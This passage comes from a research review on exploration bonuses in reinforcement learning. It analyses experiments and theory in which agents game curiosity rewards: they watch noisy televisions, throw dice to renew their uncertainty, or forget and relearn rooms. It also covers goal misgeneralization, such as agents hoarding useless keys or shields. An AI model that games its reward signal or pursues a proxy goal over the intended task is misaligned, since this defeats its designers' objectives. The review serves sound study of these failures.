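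People showed a similar pattern. Those with more achievements had visited more varied states and had more influence over the game, but their information gain was not reliably higher. This may be because the measure gives a player ln(1 + n) for trying an action n times in the same situation. A player who tries ten different actions once each scores 6.9 even if none of them does anything, while a player who repeats one useful action ten times scores only 2.4. A more exact measure of information might give a different result, since an action that never does anything soon stops being informative.

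### The same bonus under different task rewards

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) varies only the task reward. In the main game, an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further next time.

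They tested five kinds of neural network with memory and one without, and trained each one ten times for 20 million steps in every condition. One of their bonuses, E3B, rewards the agent at every step according to how different its observation is from the others in the same episode. The table gives average success rates for two of the networks, GRU and RetNet.

| Task reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B |
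|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each wrong step | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
| The same, plus 0.1 for progress along the path | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |
| The same, plus a tiny reward for revisiting known squares | 3% | 18% | 7% | 55% |

The penalty for wrong steps does not change the best plan, because an agent that has learned the path never incurs it. Without a bonus, however, all six networks ended up with a success rate of zero. The agents stayed on known safe squares until time ran out. A planner that looked far enough ahead would have accepted the small penalty to find the path, since it could use the path on every later attempt in the episode. The bonus made up for the agents' failure to plan that far ahead, as it did for the robots that were penalized for large movements.

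When the task already rewarded progress along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. The agents no longer needed a bonus to explore, and the bonus competed with a reward from which they were learning what they needed to know. E3B also resets each episode, so it keeps rewarding agents for visiting squares they have seen in thousands of earlier episodes. NovelD, which rewards only the first visit to a place in each episode, did much less harm, and it raised the success rate of one network, GatedDeltaNet, from 67% to 82%.

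The bonus does not always have to be as large as the penalty for exploring. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per wrong step, yet it freed the agents about as well as E3B's, which was 2.6 times the penalty. They conclude that the bonus works by breaking the stalemate, not by exceeding the penalty. However, NovelD concentrates its bonuses on a few steps, so if 0.3 is an average, some individual bonuses may well have exceeded the penalty.

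Information is useful only to an agent that can retain it. When the reward for reaching the goal was 1, the network without memory succeeded 6% of the time with no exploration bonus and almost never with the E3B bonus. The bonus led it to new squares, but it couldn't remember which ones were safe.

In a second game, the agent sees a cue near the start and has to remember it at a fork further on. With a narrow view, it has to search for the cue. A GRU network succeeded 50% of the time without a bonus, which is no better than guessing, and 92% of the time with the E3B bonus. Another network, Mamba-2, typically reached a steady 75% success rate after 1.3 million steps with E3B and 5.3 million without it. The bonus did not improve Mamba-2's final success rate, which was 76% with E3B and 86% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

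In a third game, the agent receives a list of symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat them in reverse. It can't seek out anything new, and neither bonus changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also checked whether agents with a bonus remembered more. They trained a separate classifier to read the invisible path from each network's memory, expecting it to do better for agents that had received the bonus. For GatedDeltaNet, the classifier did about equally well with and without the bonus, although the bonus had raised the network's success rate from 17% to 63%. For GRU and another network, LSTM, it did slightly worse with the bonus. These results are weak evidence about what the agents remembered, because the classifier also did better than chance on networks that had never been trained.

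### Choosing the weight

Malegaonkar and colleagues tried several weights and used 0.03 for all these runs. As the weight on the E3B bonus increased tenfold, RetNet's success rate rose from 30% to 47.5%, while GRU's fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. No single weight was best for both networks, even with the same task and bonus.

The best weight also varies between tasks. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares bonus weights of 0, 3, 10 and 30, with five runs of each. On a cube-handling task, 10 worked best and 3 was only slightly better than no bonus. On a maze task, all three nonzero weights helped. This bonus rewards an agent's influence over what happens next rather than its learning, but the designer must still choose a weight.

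One remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight on a schedule. Caron and colleagues describe this option and warn that a lasting bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best one. With a schedule, the designer must guess in advance when the agent will have explored enough. EIPO avoids that guess by using task reward to adjust the bonus, but in the robot tests it removed the bonus too early. Until an agent has found the reward, exploration appears only to hurt its performance.

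In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) weight the exploration bonus separately for each state. They train a small network to set the weights so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for novelty in states where novelty has tended to lead to reward, which brings the bonus closer to the value of information.

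They compared the learned weights with fixed weights from 0.1 to 2 and with an agent that had no bonus, on five small grid games with five runs of each. The best fixed weight differed from game to game. The learned weights gave faster and steadier learning in four games, including some where the agent must find a key or open doors in the right order. They plotted the weights for two of these key or door games, and in both, most weights had dropped close to the minimum by the end of training.

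The fifth game is a large empty room with a reward at a single square. The learned weights had no clear advantage there, because the network had no reward to correlate with the bonus until the agent found that square. The method can be used to learn which discoveries are useful only after some of them have led to reward. The comparison with fixed weights is also hard to interpret, because Nguyen and Nguyen multiply their learned weight by a further 0.001 and don't make clear whether they do the same to the fixed weights. If they don't, their agent received a far smaller bonus than the others.

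Testing every combination of weights soon becomes impractical with several bonuses, since five bonuses with five candidate weights each give 3,125 combinations. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes an agent that learns to change the weights as it plays. Over 40 billion steps of the dungeon game NetHack, its performance generally improved as the designers added more bonuses, while that of a rival method, SOL, got worse.

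### A bonus against planning

These experiments compare a bonus with no bonus or with another bonus. Comparing a bonus with Bayes-adaptive planning on the same problem more directly tests the difference between wanting information for its use and wanting it for its own sake. Guez and colleagues found that their Bayes-adaptive planner, BAMCP, far outscored a method with a bonus for rarely tried actions on Dearden's maze, but barely beat it on a simpler task. Since that bonus rewarded unfamiliar actions and not information gain, a better bonus might have scored closer to BAMCP.

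Three agents can be compared exactly on the two-armed bandit, which has a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.6 and an arm whose reward is unknown. The first agent chooses the arm with the higher expected reward. The second does the same but adds a bonus of 0.4 per bit of information it expects to gain from the next pull. The third plans ahead. The table gives each agent's expected task reward, excluding the bonus.

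| Pulls left | No bonus | Bonus of 0.4 per bit | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 1.800 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 2.433 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 | 3.087 |

The bonus hurts the agent when it has three pulls or fewer but produces perfect play with four or five. In a much longer game, the same bonus would be too small. With a hundred pulls left, the agent would give up the unknown arm if its first pull failed, when it should try again. The planner needs no adjustment because it accounts for the number of pulls left. Testing the bonus only on games of four or five pulls would miss these failures.

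### Rewards in unfamiliar places

When an agent with a bonus earns more task reward than the same agent without one, the bonus has made up for poor exploration. This is useful, but it doesn't show that information gain is a good guide to what information is worth. In most of these tasks, the reward lies somewhere the agent has not yet been, such as at the end of an invisible path, behind a locked door or at the far side of a room, so almost anything that sends the agent to new places will raise its score. In Crafter, the agent earns even the task reward by doing each thing for the first time in an episode.

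Many of the bonuses also reward novelty, which can differ from information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and playing with a colorful display whose workings it already understands. They prove that, for one standard bonus that rewards rarely seen observations, every policy that maximizes the bonus over any period of at least 64 steps chooses the display, so the agent never learns the only thing it could have learned from the machine.

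To test whether information gain corresponds to usefulness, researchers would need to vary the two separately. For example, they could hide the prize in a familiar part of a maze and fill the unfamiliar rooms with new but useless objects. If the bonus still helped as much as before, its benefit would not come only from sending the agent to new places.

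## Experiments in which agents manufacture surprise or uncertainty

An agent can sometimes collect an exploration bonus without exploring, by staying in one place and repeating an action whose result it can't predict. A bonus for information gain should prevent this, because an agent can't expect to gain more information over its lifetime than the entropy of its prior. But this limit holds only if the bonus actually measures information gain, the unknown stays fixed, the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and it can't tamper with its own memory. Any of these conditions can fail, though the experimental evidence is much stronger for some failures than for others.

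### A bonus that pays for noise

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent can move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It starts in the room furthest from the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

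The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent can't learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus for changing the channel never shrinks. The television "drastically" slowed learning, although agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if training went on long enough.

Even a small bonus can be worth as much as the goal if the agent keeps receiving it forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 at every step is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the goal is worth to an agent right next to it.

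One of the two versions of the agent predicted only features that help identify its own actions. Such features should leave out a television that changes by itself. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that they don't protect an agent that holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions.

Burda and colleagues had to build the trap because they hadn't seen the problem in ordinary video games. With no reward except the bonus, their agent outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the ball destroys more of them, so an agent that seeks surprise also scores points. In a two-player version of Pong, a curious agent controlled both paddles and kept the ball in play for so long that the game malfunctioned and flashed random colors.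 The agent had learned to play long rallies before it saw the colors, so this isn't good evidence that it was seeking them.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) came across a similar trap. Their agents searched 3D mazes using a standard set of nine actions, including firing a weapon. Agents with a prediction-error bonus learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition. When the researchers removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, agents with the bonus scored 72, while agents with no reward scored 191. Removing the fire action hardly helped, with scores of 87 with the bonus and 217 without it. From videos, the researchers guessed that the agents with the bonus stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

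In another test, they filled a quarter of the agent's view with a television. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on the task where the goal is hardest to find. Each visit to the goal earns 10.

| Bonus | No television | 3 images, agent switches | 30 images, agent switches | Noise, agent switches | Noise, always changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
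| Hard-to-reach views | 24.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| New squares, from true position | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

The prediction-error bonus helped slightly without the television and hurt slightly with it. But attraction to the screen can't explain every drop in the table. The agent in the last row still lost about a third of its score, even though its bonus depends on its true position, which the television doesn't affect. The screen probably made the maze harder to learn from images. On an easier task, the television cut the score of the agent with no bonus from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, so we can infer little about the prediction-error bonus from the similar drop in that agent's score.

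The prediction-error agent also did badly when the noise changed by itself. In that version the agent can't manufacture surprise, because it sees the same amount of noise wherever it goes. A large bonus at every step may obscure the differences between places.

Rewarding novelty instead of prediction error solves only part of the problem. Lidayan and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for novelty would soon stop watching a television with a few preset images, but could keep watching forever if the television had an endless supply of new ones.

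### An unknown that the agent can keep changing

Even when a bonus measures information gain, an agent can keep collecting it indefinitely if it can renew its own uncertainty. Belikov gives the example of a fair die and an agent that gets a bonus for learning the current state of the world, including which face is up. After a throw, and before the agent looks, the six faces are equally likely, so its uncertainty is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats. Looking reduces this to 0, and another throw restores it. Throwing and looking ten times gives the agent a total bonus of 17.9 nats, although its uncertainty about the face never exceeds 1.79 nats.

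This is consistent with the entropy limit. If the agent's prior uncertainty includes every future throw, the limit rises by 1.79 nats for each throw the agent can make, so it gives no protection against manufactured uncertainty.

Whether an agent can keep getting the bonus by throwing the die depends on what the bonus rewards the agent for learning. If it rewards learning only about fixed facts, such as whether the die is loaded, an agent that is already sure the die is fair gets no bonus from any throw.

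The agent's designer may be able to solve this problem with a potential-based bonus that uses minus the agent's entropy as the potential. This bonus would also penalize the agent for any uncertainty it creates. Starting from a face it knows, the agent would lose 1.79 for throwing the die and get 1.79 back for looking, for a total of 0 without discounting. Belikov therefore seems too pessimistic in suspecting that the designer can't solve the problem because every reward based on information has some version of it. The drawback of the bonus is that it rewards certainty however the agent achieves it. If the die were under a cup, the agent would get as much for turning it to six by touch as for lifting the cup and looking.

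### Learners that can be surprised again

Neural networks can forget old knowledge when they learn something new. In an extreme case, a network can remember only one of two rooms. Whenever the agent changes rooms, its prediction error starts at 1, and training brings it down to 0 while the network forgets the other room. Each change of room therefore gives the agent a reward of 1, whether the bonus is for prediction error or for reducing it. The agent can collect this reward forever by walking back and forth and relearning the same two rooms.

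Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, describe this loss of earlier learning as a weakness of bonuses based only on the latest step. They start instead from the total reduction in error across everything the agent has visited, then simplify this to the current error minus the error that will remain after training. The simplified bonus doesn't prevent the trick with the two rooms, because the error that remains just after training is 0 in both, so the agent still gets 1 for each change. Their experiments didn't measure forgetting.

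Savinov and colleagues tested a bonus for reaching views that would take more than a few steps to reach from any view in memory. The memory holds 200 views, and once it is full, new views replace randomly chosen old ones. In principle, the agent could return to places dropped from memory and collect the bonus again. If agents did this often, a smaller memory should have reduced the area they covered. But memory size made little difference to the score, which was 447 with room for 100 views and 452 with room for 500.

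The memory also starts empty in each episode, so an agent can earn a bonus again for visiting a familiar kind of place. This can hurt performance, as the experiments show for the bonus based on true position, which also resets each episode. In a game about collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, agents with that bonus scored 8.97 and agents with no bonus scored 9.41. Videos showed the agents with the bonus sometimes running around too much and missing objects.

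An agent rewarded when a committee of networks disagrees can also keep returning to a noisy source, because the networks disagree about it until they have seen many readings. If five networks each learn the average of their own random sample of the same n readings, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions, the bonus is about 0.8 × N/n, where N is the variance of the noise. For a noisy source with N = 100 and a quiet one with N = 1, the bonuses are equal only when the agent has taken a hundred times as many readings of the noisy source. After 1,000 readings of the noisy source and 10 of the quiet one, for example, both bonuses are 0.08, but the next reading would provide about 0.07 bits about the quiet source's average and only 0.0007 bits about the noisy source's.

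Even an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can be surprised forever if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the agent watches the machine that alternates strictly between heads and tails, but considers only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. It starts at even odds. Heads makes it 75% confident in the first coin, and tails brings it back to 50%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.189 bits for the first change and 0.208 for the second. After six flips the agent has collected 1.19 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with, and the total can keep growing forever. If the agent had also considered a fair coin, it would have settled on that hypothesis and the bonus would have faded.

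Burda and colleagues argue that a model too limited to predict the world, a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the world would cause the same trouble as the television. They didn't test the effect of a limited model separately, but one of their comparisons is suggestive. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, while agents that predicted simpler features did better. They think that raw pixels are hard to predict and that small, irrelevant details may dominate the error. The agents that lingered near textured walls in Savinov and colleagues' mazes may also have had too limited a model, since those walls contained no random television, but that experiment didn't isolate the cause either.

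### Control over memory and messages

An agent that could erase its own memories could repeatedly earn a bonus for the same information. Savinov and colleagues' agents couldn't do this, because the designers decided when to wipe the memory and which views to drop from it.

The known examples of agents that manage their own records or beliefs for a bonus are theoretical. Belikov imagines an agent with a notebook and a reward for empowerment, its influence over what it later observes. The agent earns the most by writing random symbols, because it can produce many different pages and each page shows exactly what it did. With an alphabet of 26 letters, each letter earns 4.7 bits. Two agents could do the same with messages. If one sends one of 16 messages at random and the other has a different, predictable reply to each, the sender earns 4 bits per exchange, though neither has said anything useful.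 These rewards are for influence, not learning, so they don't violate the entropy limit on information gain.

Forgetting is more dangerous for a knowledge-seeker than the delusion box, because what it learns the second time can be perfectly true.

### What the remedies fix

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the noisy television problem emerged soon after researchers began using prediction error as a bonus in random environments. The first solution, from 1991, was to reward **learning progress**, meaning a decrease in prediction error over time.

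Bhaskara and Wang tested this and several other bonuses on a 30×30 grid. Each square in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, which the agent can learn. Each square in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the border and moves for 35,000 steps. The table gives its final error in predicting the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

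| What the agent gets a bonus for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar patterns (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Squares it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Learning progress in one step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar squares (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

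Rewarding learning progress worked far better than rewarding raw prediction error but still worse than moving at random. One likely reason is that a predictor always adjusts its prediction towards the result it has just seen. Unless its learning gradually slows, as it had to in Linke and colleagues' test, even random results keep looking like progress.

The comparison with random moves partly reflects the grid's layout, which has no walls, so an agent that wanders at random easily reaches the learnable half. The two bonuses for unfamiliar squares gave very different results, 5.59 and 2.22, which suggests that the details of a method can matter as much as the idea behind it.

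Bhaskara and Wang's own method subtracts an estimate of the noise that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate by predicting the model's error just after each update. The critic only has to learn how hard each square is to predict, which is easier than learning the pattern. In the noisy half, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise by step 400. The agent learned faster than any other agent without inside knowledge, but it still spent 29% of its last 5,000 steps in the noisy half. An otherwise similar agent that knew the true noise spent only about 5% there, so most of the time the first agent spent there was due to errors in the estimate.

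Some of these errors correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise in a square, the agent keeps returning, and each visit improves the estimate. If the critic mistakes a learnable square for noise, the error may last longer, because the bonus disappears and the agent has less reason to return.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* also relies on estimating the noise. Subtracting the noise removes the bonus for a fair coin, but also for any pattern the model is too limited to learn, so the agent ignores such patterns. Bhaskara and Wang defend this as an efficient use of a limited network, since it directs the agent to things the network can learn.

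*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the predictor use information about the random part of an outcome after it has happened. If the predictor learns that the coin landed heads, it can "predict" heads without error, so the agent gets no bonus for the flip. The difficulty is to give the predictor only the random part. If the hindsight information also included what was behind a door, for example, the agent would get no bonus for learning that either. The researchers added the method to an existing agent, BYOL-Explore, and tested it with persistent noise and with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.

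Other remedies change **what counts as new**. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes a network trained to represent neighboring frames as similarly as possible. The representations of random television images should then all be close to the same average, which is easy to predict. This is the paper's intuition, not an experimental result, and the same averaging might hide a brief but important signal. Savinov and colleagues give agents a bonus for hard-to-reach views. A new channel earns no bonus because it is only one step away from the last one. Agents with this bonus outscored those with a prediction-error bonus in every television test, but on the hardest task they still lost between 44% and 70% of their score.

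Belikov proposes **limits on energy**, which would change the environment rather than the bonus. Every action would use energy, and a tired agent would move weakly and unpredictably until it found food. He expects this to stop an agent from playing with one toy forever, but has not yet tested it. The agent might eat and then go back to its toy. The proposal could also backfire for an agent with a prediction-error bonus, which could let itself get tired because its unpredictable movements would be a new source of surprise.

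None of these remedies measures whether information is useful. An agent with a perfect estimate of the noise would still study every learnable pattern in the grid, even if none of them were useful.

### Would an agent do this if it wanted information only for its use?

An agent that seeks only the goal has no use for another random picture. Lidayan and colleagues likewise point out that watching the television doesn't increase the value of information, even though the prediction error stays high. Each channel change also delays the goal, which reduces the goal's value by 1% with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent might try a few channels if it thought one of them could show a map of the maze, but it would stop once that became unlikely. It would not normally throw a die just to learn the result, or forget a room to learn it again.

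The exception is a task that rewards the agent for using knowledge that becomes worthless once used. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for a correct report of which face of a die is up, but accepts only one report per throw. After reporting the face, the agent gains nothing more from knowing it, so it throws the die again, looks and makes another report, for as long as the machine keeps giving rewards. An onlooker might conclude that the agent enjoys finding out how dice land, even though it does so only for the reward.

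A small change to the rules would separate the two motives. If the machine pays for every correct report, whether or not the die has moved, an agent that wants only the payment will leave the die alone and report the same face at every step. Suppose throwing, looking and reporting take one step each. An agent that also gets a bonus for learning the face will throw the die again if the bonus is more than 2 per throw, or about 1.12 per nat, because it earns more by making itself uncertain than by using what it knows.

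## Experiments with agents trained on task reward alone

The agents that stopped to change television channels did so because their designers rewarded them for surprise. Experiments show fairly clearly that agents trained only on their task can also learn to seek information, because it helps them do the task. They might then also seek information they can't use, but the evidence on this is indirect.

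### Learning to explore from reward alone

An agent can learn that exploring increases its reward only if it meets many situations where this is true. Meta-reinforcement learning provides these situations by training one agent with memory on a long series of related tasks, such as thousands of multi-armed slot machines with different payout rates. Memorizing the best arm of one machine doesn't help on the next, so the agent earns the most reward by learning a general way to find the best arm. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) credits two earlier papers, *RL²* by Duan and colleagues and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang and colleagues, with showing that a network can learn to explore just by maximizing reward.

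Rentschler and Roberts proposed that such exploration needs three conditions:

- the same task comes back often enough for early discoveries to stay useful;
- the agent remembers its earlier attempts;
- training credits an action for rewards that arrive much later.

They tested the conditions by removing them one at a time. Their bandit has three arms, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. After every pull, a new machine replaces the old one with probability 1/n, so a machine lasts n pulls on average. For a planner, this works like a discount factor of 1 − 1/n. In the earlier bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.6, the untested arm is worth trying only if a machine lasts more than about three pulls on average.

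The agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which Rentschler and Roberts retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. In the table, an agent that knows the best arm would score 1 and random choice would score 0. Epsilon-greedy usually pulls the arm that looks best and sometimes a random one. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of payment rates from its probability distribution over them and pulls the arm that would be best if those rates were correct.

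| Average pulls per machine | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The network did better than both standard methods. Rentschler and Roberts expected this because those methods aim at good results in the very long run. The network's score also depended on how much of its record it could see. It scored −0.052 with the last 32 tokens (the small units into which it divides its input), 0.547 with 64 and 0.704 with 1,024. Its best score was 0.792, with 256 tokens.

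The second task was Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t. The network scored 0.670 when the grid stayed the same for an average of 30 attempts, and −0.050 when the grid changed after every attempt. Cutting its memory to 256 tokens, which had not hurt performance in the bandit task, lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120. Each attempt at Frozen Lake takes up many more tokens than a bandit attempt, so the shortened memory holds fewer of them.

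To remove the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the network to maximize only the reward from its current attempt. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. In the bandit, where an attempt is a single pull, the score hardly changed, which surprised them. They suggest that the network's estimates vary almost randomly with the details of its record, but vary less as evidence accumulates, so the network behaves roughly like Thompson sampling. They admit that they have not established this.

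Part of the explanation may be simply that an agent that always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward also switches after bad luck. With the same prior as in the earlier bandit, one failure lowers its estimate for an arm to 1/3, while its estimates for untried arms stay at 1/2. Under either explanation, the network tries new arms without placing any value on information, since it was trained to maximize only the reward from the current pull.

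### Judging exploration by reward

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without a recurring task or without memory, but they judge exploration mainly by how much reward the agent earns, which can't support that conclusion. When every pull is on a new machine, nothing the agent learns can help it, so every possible agent has an expected score of 0, including one that explores as much as it can. Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls are left, so it explores just as readily on a machine that is about to disappear, and it too scored about zero. The network with 32 tokens has a similar problem because it soon forgets what it has found. The low scores show that exploring no longer increased reward, but they don't show whether the agents had stopped exploring.

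They also recorded which squares the network visited in one Frozen Lake grid over ten trials, and describe it as exploring widely at first and later settling on good routes. The figures fit this description only in part. The network spent 85% of its time on two squares in its first three attempts, and 73% on the same two from the eighth attempt onwards. The clearest change is that it learned to avoid the holes, where it spent about 9% of its time at first and 0.2% later. In some trials it never found the goal. In others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, as an agent that seeks only reward might well do.

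The best evidence that the network explored for the sake of later reward is the drop from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake when training did not credit an attempt for rewards in later ones. The two versions were otherwise identical, with the same memory and the same recurring grids. This suggests that task reward alone can teach an agent to seek useful information, at least in small tasks that repeat.

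Two details of the method limit this conclusion. The network had already learned from a great deal of text, so task reward was not its only training. It also learned the tasks from records of random play, so it never had to find rare rewards by itself. Where reward is rare, designers often still add a bonus. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, 2016) studied agents that could acquire only a limited amount of information each turn, and found that rewards related to information gain could improve their performance on the task. *MetaCURE* (2020) describes a bonus for meta-reinforcement learning equal to the difference between the errors of two predictors, one that sees the agent's history and one that also knows which task the agent is in. The bonus therefore measures how much the agent would gain from identifying the task. Random noise should add nothing to it, because neither predictor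 can foresee the noise.

### How a means could become an end

An agent that seeks information only when it increases reward is still treating information as a means. But training can instill a tendency to act without the reason for it. For example, an agent might win a prize by reading a panel and then opening the door indicated there.

1. At first, only opening the right door brings reward. The training algorithm then raises its value estimates for situations that tend to come just before, such as having read the panel.
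2. Reading a panel now raises the estimated value immediately, so the algorithm strengthens the tendency to read panels.
3. If every panel in training was useful, the agent never had to learn to read only those that a choice depends on.
4. After training, a panel about something else can set off the same tendency.

A few useless panels in training may not be enough to prevent this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, training can return any policy within ε of the best average score, and a fraction α of the training situations reveal a difference between the intended goal and some other goal. A policy that pursues the other goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no more than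 ε, training can return that policy. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. That depends on what the network learns most easily.

An agent may lose very little reward each time it reads useless information. Suppose reading a panel reduces the reward by 0.02 and the prize is worth 1. An agent that has to guess between two doors wins half the time, and the random variation in its winnings hides the small loss from reading a useless panel. The difference would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, after about 5,000 rounds in which the agent reads the panel and 5,000 in which it doesn't. If 1% of the panels in training are useless, collecting those rounds would take about a million rounds of training.

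An agent's learned value estimates can even conflict with its learned behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The network's value estimates were highest at the wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place that its own estimates rated highest. Researchers therefore can't determine what an agent pursues from its value estimates alone.

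### Collecting more keys than there are chests

In the experiment closest to a test of terminal curiosity, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it picked up keys and used one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

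The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

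This shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but it doesn't show that the agent had come to value keys for their own sake. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current picture alone, so it could not learn during the test that the spare keys were useless. It therefore could not have passed the test of changing an agent's beliefs about what a thing leads to. Its attempts to reach the keys in the corner suggest that it was partly responding to the image of a key. Training had also given it little reason to avoid detours, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only 1%.

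Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar game to find out how many training mazes with spare keys are needed to prevent the problem. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent continued to collect too many keys until about 10% of the mazes had spare keys. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in just 2% of levels. This difference is consistent with the theorem, because the agent loses much less reward by collecting a spare key than by missing a coin.

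They also tried training methods in which a second program selects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods usually worked even when mazes with spare keys were rarer. One did worse than ordinary training in this game because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's past results, and the agent had seldom done well in mazes with few chests.

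In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields were useful only against the monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples as a result. Another agent trained on 100-step episodes and so experienced a world without monsters during training. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. The first agent's preference fell somewhere between wanting shields only when they helped and always preferring them to apples.

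Shah and colleagues also describe a language model that asked a needless question, though it had learned from ten examples in its instructions and not from reward. Each example was a sum with two unknown numbers, which the model had to ask for. The model picked up a habit of asking, and when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" Although the question looks like curiosity, the answer provides 0 bits, so an agent that wanted information would have had no reason to ask.

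### Searching for a reward function

Task reward can also produce an agent that seeks information for its own sake if a designer searches over reward functions and judges each one only by the task reward that a learner trained on it earns. Langosco and colleagues describe work from 2010 by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, who observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a different one. Both papers draw an analogy with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

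Zheng and colleagues automated such a search in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). Their method repeats the following steps over many simulated lifetimes:

1. Start an agent with a random policy on a task drawn from some collection.
2. Train the agent over a lifetime of many episodes, using a learned intrinsic reward.
3. Add up the task reward it earns over that lifetime.
4. Adjust the intrinsic reward to increase this total.

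This method produces a reward function that makes agents explore, whereas earlier meta-reinforcement learning produced a policy that explores. A designer can reuse the reward function to train other agents. Lidayan and colleagues list five papers from 2018 to 2021 that learned intrinsic rewards or similar additions to the reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), the agent learns its own reward during training, with the help of exploration bonuses.

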